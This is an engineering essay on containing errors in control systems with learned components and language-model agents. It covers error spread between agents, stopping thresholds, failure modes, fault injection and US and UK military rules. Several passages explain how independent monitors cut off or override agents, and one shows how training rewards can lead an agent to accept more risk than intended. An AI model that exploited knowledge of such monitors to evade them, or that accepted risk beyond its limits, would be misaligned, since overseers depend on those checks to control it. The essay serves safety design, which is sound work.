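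Errors can also spread by routes that aren't in the diagram. A fault may create a link between two modules that normally have none, or an error may leave the software, affect the machine and return through a sensor. Hiller and colleagues saw the second case when errors in the rotation count set off a check on the measured pressure, although the software had no path between the two. The wrong count had changed the braking, which changed the pressure at the sensor.

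The measured figures are for a single bit that flips once, and a constant offset or a frozen reading could behave quite differently. A permeability of zero also doesn't prove that an error did no harm, because the error may have corrupted a module's internal state without yet affecting the output.

The same caution applies to barriers. In the example above, adding a second barrier that stops 95% of errors would reduce 0.018 to 0.0009, but only if it is as effective against the errors that get past the first. If both are range checks with the same limits, the second stops nothing the first missed, and the figure stays at 0.018.

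Engineers need to measure permeability differently for neural networks. Hiller and colleagues counted any difference from the fault-free run as an error, but almost any change to a network's input changes its output slightly, so most networks would have a permeability near 1. Engineers would have to count only differences that matter for the machine's operation, such as a throttle command that is off by more than five percentage points. They would also need a separate figure for each kind of fault, since a frozen camera image can do far more harm than a black one.

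### What learned components add

The Yorktown's computers at least failed visibly. A learned engine controller would probably have turned the zero into an ordinary-looking fuel command, and neither memory protection nor a range check on the output would have stopped it.

Fenn and colleagues warn that a simple range check may not be enough to show whether a learned component's output is safe in its context. A monitor may also have to reject outputs produced under operating conditions where the network performs badly, which makes the monitor more complex and therefore harder to verify.

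Learned components can also share weaknesses that a wiring diagram doesn't show. Two agents that run the same neural network have the same weaknesses even on separate computers, and a faulty update can give both a new one at the same time, which is a good reason to install updates on one machine first.

Agents built on language models may also share a written memory. Suppose an agent at the chemical tank writes "Level sensor faulty, ignore it", and two others read the note and record the same conclusion. The memory now holds three statements that look independent but come from one source. The agents may keep ignoring the sensor after a technician repairs it, and the notes, like the Yorktown's zero, survive a restart. If each note recorded its origin, software could count the three as one and delete them together.

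Training data offer an even slower route. Suppose a miscalibrated probe makes an airspeed estimator read 2 metres per second too high, and engineers regularly retrain the estimator on flight logs. In 80% of the logs, the "correct" speed is the estimator's own output, and in the rest it comes from an accurate reference. After the technicians fix the probe, the network still learns an error of about 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 metres per second in the next round, then 1.28, then 1.02. Halving the error takes about three rounds of retraining. If all the labels came from the estimator, the error would never shrink. (This assumes that the network learns the average of its labels.)

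### Errors that agents pass to each other

Researchers have begun to measure how errors spread in teams of language-model agents, but so far mostly on questions and computer tasks rather than physical control. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of organising a team, including a chain, a debate and a mesh in which agents exchange messages freely. The agents answered questions that required facts from several documents. The researchers inserted an error into either the input shared by all the agents or that of a single agent.

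An error in the input shared by all the agents reduced accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while an error in one agent's input reduced it by only about 2 to 4 points. The largest model was the most accurate without errors, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points when the shared input was bad. Accuracy fell from 38% to 8% for a smaller model's mesh, but only from 34% to 28% for the same model's team with a feedback loop.

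This is a reason to give agents in a control system separate sources of data, since agents that all read the same bad database have little to correct it with. The small loss from a single bad input offers limited reassurance, because the other agents in those teams could still influence the final answer. An agent that operates a valve directly may act before anyone corrects it.

Yu and colleagues also predicted how errors spread, using a method close to error permeability. They measured how much each agent's output changed when its input changed, separately for four types of error. They then multiplied these responses along each path and added the results across paths, which is valid because the figures are sizes of change, not probabilities. The predictions put the different conditions in nearly the right order, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.47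 for predicting directly from the original error to the final answer. The predicted sizes were less reliable, with an average error that ranged from 0.02 to 0.49 across ten subject areas, on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictions may be accurate enough to choose where to put a barrier, but not to calculate how often the system will fail.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) treats an error in a team of agents much like an infection. In the early stages, its model is

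s(t+1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA) s(t)

Here s(t) lists how far each agent has adopted the error at step t, β is the rate at which agents adopt it from each other, δ is the rate at which they correct it, A records which agents are connected, and I is the identity matrix. The error grows at first if

βρ(A) > δ

where ρ(A), the spectral radius of A, measures how well connected the team is. For five agents that all exchange messages, ρ is 4. For one central agent connected to four others, it is 2. With made-up rates of β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, the error grows by 10% a step in the fully connected team and shrinks by 10% a step in the centralised one.

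The fitted curves closely followed the measured spread in several kinds of team. The individual rates are harder to trust, because one version of the model often fitted best with adoption at its maximum and no correction. Engineers can still use the condition in design to slow an error, either by removing connections or by improving the agents' ability to correct what they receive.

The evidence for central checking is mixed. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. From records of the agents' work, it estimated an "error amplification" factor of 17.2 for agents working independently and 4.4 for teams with a central coordinator. This doesn't mean that coordination cut failures to a quarter, because the factor had no significant relationship with performance once the analysis accounted for other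 features of the teams (p = 0.658). The independent agents also didn't communicate, so they were duplicating mistakes that nobody corrected, rather than spreading them to one another.

Centralised teams also used 285% more tokens, the units of text a model processes, than a single agent. In a plant, that extra processing could use up the time available for a decision. Every error and every correction must also pass through the central checker, so if it accepts a false reading, it can pass that reading to the whole team.

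### Conditions for containment

Engineers can reasonably claim that a learned agent's errors will stay within its region only if all of these conditions hold:

- The designers have listed every route out of the region, including stored data, shared models, training logs and the machine itself.
- A failure inside the region can't overwrite, delay or block anything outside it.
- Everything that uses the agent's output can do without it for a stated time, and has a planned response when that time runs out.
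- At least one check on the output uses information that the agent's own bad inputs can't have affected.
- Restarting a component doesn't reload the bad value, and the operators can find and remove whatever the agent derived from it.
- New settings and retrained models reach one unit before they reach the others.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet because independent information usually requires another sensor. Partitioning also helps least with this condition.

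An agent that meets all six can still do damage through the actuators it is allowed to move, so its designers also need to limit how far it can move them before something outside the region intervenes. Suppose an agent can change a fuel valve by 2 percentage points a second, and a monitor with its own flow meter takes 3 seconds to detect a problem and cut the agent off. The valve can then move at most 6 points in the wrong direction. If the engine tolerates an error of 10 points, the agent's mistake doesn't spread to the engine. The 6-point limit no longer applies if the monitor reads its fuel flow from the same database as the agent.

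## Choosing a failure response and testing it

Barriers limit how far an error spreads, but every function that relied on the faulty part still needs a planned response. A crew that loses navigation advice can use a chart, while an aircraft that loses its flight controls may crash within seconds. Designers therefore have to choose between silent, safe and operational failure one function at a time. Four questions settle most of the choice:

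- Can the machine reach a safe state from where it is?
- How soon does harm follow if nothing intervenes?
- What does silence do to the rest of the system?
- Can the checks identify the bad input, or only detect that there is one?

| Function | Reachable safe state | Time to harm | Effect of silence | What the checks must establish | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation advice to a crew | Yes, the crew navigate by other means | Minutes to hours | Small, if the crew notice | That something is wrong | Fail-silent, with an alarm |
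| Ship's propulsion | In open water, but not in a narrow channel | Minutes | The ship drifts and steers badly | A limit on the error | Fail-degraded, at a fixed engine speed |
| Flight control of a fixed-wing aircraft | Only by continuing to fly | A second or two | Nothing moves the control surfaces | Which input is bad, or a limit on the error | Fail-operational, then fail-degraded |
| Collision avoidance | Normal flight under a pilot, or the kerb for a driverless car | Seconds | Small under a pilot, severe without one | That something is wrong | Fail-silent under a pilot, fail-safe without one |
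| Weapon release | Yes, until launch | Immediate and irreversible | The target goes unengaged | That something is wrong | Fail-safe, with no release as the default |

Holding fire is usually the safe state for a weapon, but a ship under missile attack may be lost if its defences do not fire. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports critics' warning at a Washington hearing that AI could select targets faster than people can authenticate them. Human approval adds little protection if the person approving has no time to compare the target with a second source. After launch, holding fire is no longer possible, so the weapon needs another planned response, such as disarming itself.

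The choice of failure response also determines the architecture. One standard aviation design uses a monitor to disconnect a complex function or mark its output as invalid. Fenn and colleagues point out that this assumes losing the function matters less than a wrong output. This assumption holds for navigation advice and usually for weapon release, but not for flight control, which also needs a backup.

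Civil aviation standards grade development rigour from level E, the lowest, to level A. When a monitor checks a complex function, designers can develop the monitor to level A and the function to level C. When the function has a backup, the guidance lets them develop the main function to level A and a sufficiently independent backup to level C. Fenn and colleagues suggest that, for a learned main function, designers could instead develop the backup to level A and the main function to level C. A learned flight controller would then save little development work, because engineers would still have to build a conventional backup to level A.

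### When to stop

Suppose p is the probability that an input is bad, H is the harm from acting on a bad input, and C is the cost of stopping, in the same units as H. Acting on the input causes an expected harm of pH, so the system should stop when

C < pH, or p > C/H

With H at 50 and a stopping cost of 1, stopping is justified whenever p is above 2%. If the stopping cost is 20, the threshold rises to 40%.

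An alarm doesn't supply p directly. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is bad, and a check raises the alarm for 95% of bad inputs and 1% of good ones. After an alarm,

p = (0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 8.7%

A p of 8.7% justifies stopping when the loss from stopping is 1, but not when it is 20. A second alarm from an equally good, independent check raises p to 90%, which justifies stopping in both cases. If the second check reads the same sensor in much the same way, p may stay close to 8.7%.

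The system can often slow down instead of stopping. Suppose slowing down causes a loss of 2 and halves the harm from a bad input, while stopping causes a loss of 20 and prevents all of the harm. If p is the probability that the input is bad, the expected losses are 50p for carrying on, 2 + 25p for slowing down and 20 for stopping. Carrying on has the lowest expected loss when p is below 8%, slowing down between 8% and 72%, and stopping above 72%. Without the option to slow down, the system would run at full performance until p reached 40%.

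Stopping may not prevent all the harm either. If half of it would happen anyway, the original thresholds double, to 4% and 80%.

The rule's serious limitation is that it puts delays and deaths on one scale and compares averages. For catastrophic failures, regulators instead set a maximum probability, such as commercial aviation's one per billion flight hours. Designers can still use the rule to choose between responses that meet the limit.

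### The same alarm in different phases

The harm from stopping can change within seconds. The next table applies the rule to the invented aircraft after one airspeed alarm, with p at 8.7% and H held at 50 for simplicity. The harm values are made up.

| Phase | What stopping means | Cost | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked | Stay on the ground | 0.5 | 1% | Stop |
| Slow part of the take-off run | Brake | 1 | 2% | Stop |
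| Fast part of the take-off run | Brake and probably leave the runway | 30 | 60% | Continue |
| Cruise | Give up the survey and land | 3 | 6% | Stop |
| Landing, at 20 metres | Climb away on a doubtful airspeed | 15 | 30% | Continue |

"Continue" means continuing the manoeuvre. The autopilot can still ignore the suspect airspeed and fly by pitch and engine power. Before each take-off, airline crews similarly calculate a speed called V1, above which they continue the take-off even if an engine fails.

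Any such table depends on knowing the phase, which the software has to infer from inputs that may also be wrong. An F-35A crashed in Alaska after its software switched in the air to the control rules meant for the ground. If the phase is uncertain, the software should choose the response whose worst outcome is least harmful. It should therefore leave the flight controls active, which does little harm if the aircraft is parked, because disabling them at 500 metres would destroy the aircraft.

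The harm from stopping also depends on how many other machines are stopping. If one stalled taxi causes 1 unit of harm but each of several hundred causes 20, as might happen in a power cut like San Francisco's, the threshold rises from 2% to 40%. A car can't detect from its own sensors how many others have stopped, so the company would have to tell it.

### Should the agent choose its own failure mode?

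The main argument against letting a learned agent choose its own failure response is that the bad input also affects that choice. If ice holds the readings from both airspeed probes at 30 metres per second, they look normal, and the agent has no reason to leave normal operation. Fenn and colleagues warned that learned components may also be worse than traditional software at detecting their own errors.

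Training also sets a stopping threshold, possibly one nobody intended, as the penalty for wrong answers did for the image classifier that could abstain. An agent that earns 1 for finishing a task, 0 for stopping and −10 for an accident should learn to continue until the chance of an accident reaches 9.1%. If the real consequences justify stopping at 2%, the agent will accept risks more than four times as high as it should. Raising the accident penalty to 49 would correct the threshold, but only if the agent estimates the chance of an accident accurately, which is least likely on inputs unlike its training data.

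Giving the network this choice would also undermine the safety argument. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) describes a design in which engineers verify a command filter so that they don't have to verify the neural network fully. Simplex uses a verified safeguard for the same reason. If the network could decide when the filter applied, engineers would have to verify that decision too, which would again require verifying the network.

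The argument for letting the agent choose is that rules written in advance also fail. Watchkeeper's rules rejected suspect airspeeds, but averaged them anyway when no others were left. No table can list every combination of faults, and an agent with a camera may have evidence the rules don't use, such as ice on a wing. Taking the choice away from the agent could discard the best information on board.

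That is a good reason to use the agent's information but not to give it the final decision. When the agent reports the "unknown" status that Zheng and colleagues propose, a separate monitor can treat the report as further evidence about p. Suppose the agent reports "unknown" for 60% of bad inputs and 5% of good ones. The report multiplies the odds that the input is bad by 12. By itself it raises p from 0.1% to only 1.2%, but combined with the airspeed alarm it raises p from 8.7% to 53%. (This again assumes that the agent and the check make independent errors.)

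The agent could also request a response from a list of those that engineers have tested for the current phase. Conventional code should decide whether to grant the request, and the agent shouldn't be able to cancel a response once it has begun. A rule that let the agent be "more cautious" would be too vague, because an action that is cautious on a runway, such as stopping, would be fatal in the air.

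### Injecting faults

Fault injection tests how a system fails by deliberately feeding it bad inputs, because engineers can't establish this by waiting for faults to occur. Hobbs and colleagues, in their analysis of a proposed flight test, cite an estimate that traditional verification of an autonomous control system could take hundreds of billions of hours. Fault injection shortens that time. It has to involve the whole system because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, a model's strong benchmark results don't show that the machine around it will fail safely.

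Where testers inject the fault determines which part of the design they are testing.

| Place | What it tests | On the invented aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor itself | The whole chain, including the physics | Tape over probe A |
| The sensor's message | The input checks | Freeze the reading at 30 |
| After the input checks | The agent | Send it a false 30 marked as valid |
| Stored data | Start-up checks and restarts | Replace the stall speed with a zero |
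| The agent's output | The monitor and backup | Command idle throttle and a hard pull together |
| The monitor's own sensor | Whether anything else can catch the fault | Freeze the monitor's airspeed as well |

The tests should cover missing, late, impossible and conflicting values, as well as constant offsets, slow drift, frozen readings and signals that drop in and out. In one robot, a frozen camera image did far more harm than a black one, so a single test called "camera failure" would be misleading. Commands need to be tested as well as sensor readings, and testers can duplicate a command, delay it, or send two that conflict.

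Testing combinations of faults soon becomes unmanageable. With 12 inputs, 8 kinds of fault, 6 phases and 5 starting moments, there are 2,880 single-fault tests, which take two days at one minute each. Testing every pair of faulty inputs would take 88 days, and every group of three more than six years. Parallel simulations help, but testers should give priority to faults with a shared cause, such as rain on both probes, one bad database entry or one power supply. They should also inject a new fault while the system is still handling an earlier one. The F-35A in Utah crashed when its software repeatedly switched air data sources.

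Each run should record at least four things:

- **Detection delay**, from the start of the fault to the alarm. The slowest runs matter more than the average, because one late alarm can be enough to lose the aircraft.
- **Unsafe actions.** Hobbs and colleagues use a method that counts a command as unsafe if the controller gives it in the wrong context, fails to give it when needed, keeps it up for too long or too short a time, or gives it too early or too late. Testers can judge the failure response by the same list. For example, a backup that adds power correctly but stops after one second has failed on duration.
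- **Needless stops**, both in fault-free runs and in runs where the fault was harmless.
- **Recovery**, including how long the system takes to resume normal operation and whether anything derived from the bad value remains.

The stopping rule can combine some of these measurements. Suppose 1 flight in 1,000 has a bad input, H is 50 and C is 1. Design X misses 5% of bad inputs and stops needlessly on 1 flight in 1,000. Design Y misses only 1% but stops needlessly on 1 flight in 20. Leaving out the justified stops, which are nearly equal, X costs

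0.001 × 0.05 × 50 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.0035

per flight. The same calculation gives 0.0505 for Y, about 14 times as much. Y would be the better design only if H were above roughly 1,200. A test that reported only missed faults would have picked Y.

Injecting faults at random can miss every dangerous case. In *ML-Based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Jha, Banerjee and colleagues tested Nvidia's and Baidu's driving software, which uses learned components to perceive the road. Their tool, DriveFI, uses a statistical model of how the software's variables affect each other to predict which faults, in which situations, would leave the car without enough clear road to stop. It found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours, while several weeks of random injection found none.

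The likely reason is that most faults do no harm. The next good value replaces a single wrong one before it can cause harm, unless the car already has very little safety margin. Testers should therefore spend much of their time on states from which the car can barely recover. But the 561 faults can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because the tool searched for the worst cases instead of sampling faults as often as they occur on the road. It also searched for collisions, so the result is weak evidence about needless stops.

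Engineers can make tests near a system's limits safer by simulating part of the test. In the flight test that Hobbs and colleagues propose, a neural network flies a wingman that joins up with a lead aircraft. The lead can be a real jet, a simulator flown by a person on the ground, or a computer simulation. With a simulated lead, testers could send the wingman a false position without risking a real collision.

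### US military rules

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires a weapon to complete engagements within the time, area and other limits that commanders intended. A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. Ending the engagement is a fail-safe response, though the directive doesn't use that term.

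This requirement works only if the weapon detects that it can't stay within its limits. A weapon given false position data may calculate that it is still inside the permitted area. The directive counts jamming, spoofing and decoys as causes of failure. Jamming can block the operator's link as well as the sensors, and the weapon then has to end the engagement because it can't get operator input.

The directive also defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, so a weapon that never fires would not satisfy it. The stopping rule involves the same trade-off, but the directive sets no values for harm, loss from stopping or acceptable probability.

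Its testing requirements are more specific. After initial operational testing, each new or revised operating state needs its own tests, as the Pentagon's test director requires, and changes in how the system moves between states may require retesting the whole system. A degraded mode would count as an operating state. Going from five modes to six raises the maximum number of transitions between them from 20 to 30, so each extra fallback adds considerably to the testing.

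Before fielding a weapon that requires senior review, officials must also confirm that someone is monitoring for changes in its environment, data inputs and use, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, such as an uncrewed cargo aircraft. It also exempts some weapons from the senior review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or mass attacks. In such attacks, holding fire is most dangerous and the operator has the least time.

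The 2023 text may soon be replaced. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed it as the latest version. On 5 June a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In July, Just Security described the update as pending, and no replacement appears to have been published by early December. A Senate panel has separately approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

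Aircraft must also meet airworthiness criteria, whether or not they carry weapons. Rowanhill and colleagues examined two sections of the US military's airworthiness handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C, and identified two criteria that a complex neural controller can't practically meet by direct verification. One requires engineers to evaluate the software for its contribution to hazards, and the other requires a plan to verify all of the system's functions.

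Rowanhill and colleagues propose meeting both criteria with a structured argument that the safety filter works. For the hazard criterion, the argument covers only the hazards that the filter's limits prevent. The proof also works step by step, showing that if the aircraft's present state is safe, the filter can keep the next one safe. A false reading undermines the assumption that the present state is safe. They leave faults in the implementation to the handbook's existing methods, which is reasonable for broken hardware but less so for a sensor that works normally and gives a false value.

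### The UK directive and industrial guidance

The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (November 2024), covers military AI in general, whereas the American directive covers only weapons. It applies the ministry's ethical principles, which include reliability, and makes senior officers responsible for ensuring that their organisations follow them. This establishes who must answer for a system's risks, but engineers must still choose between silence, a safe state and degraded operation, and justify that choice for the particular equipment.

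The most direct advice for industrial plants is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published with Australian and other partner agencies in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, such as pumps and power stations. The document advises operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions, plan for AI to fail without disrupting critical operations, and include AI in their incident response plans. It also advises against using language models to make safety decisions for such equipment.

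That advice would keep the language-model agent at the chemical tank from being the only protection against an overflow. But the document is guidance, not regulation, and "human in the loop" doesn't specify what the valve should do if nobody answers. The plant's engineers still have to set the deadline for an answer and the default action, and test both with a false level reading.
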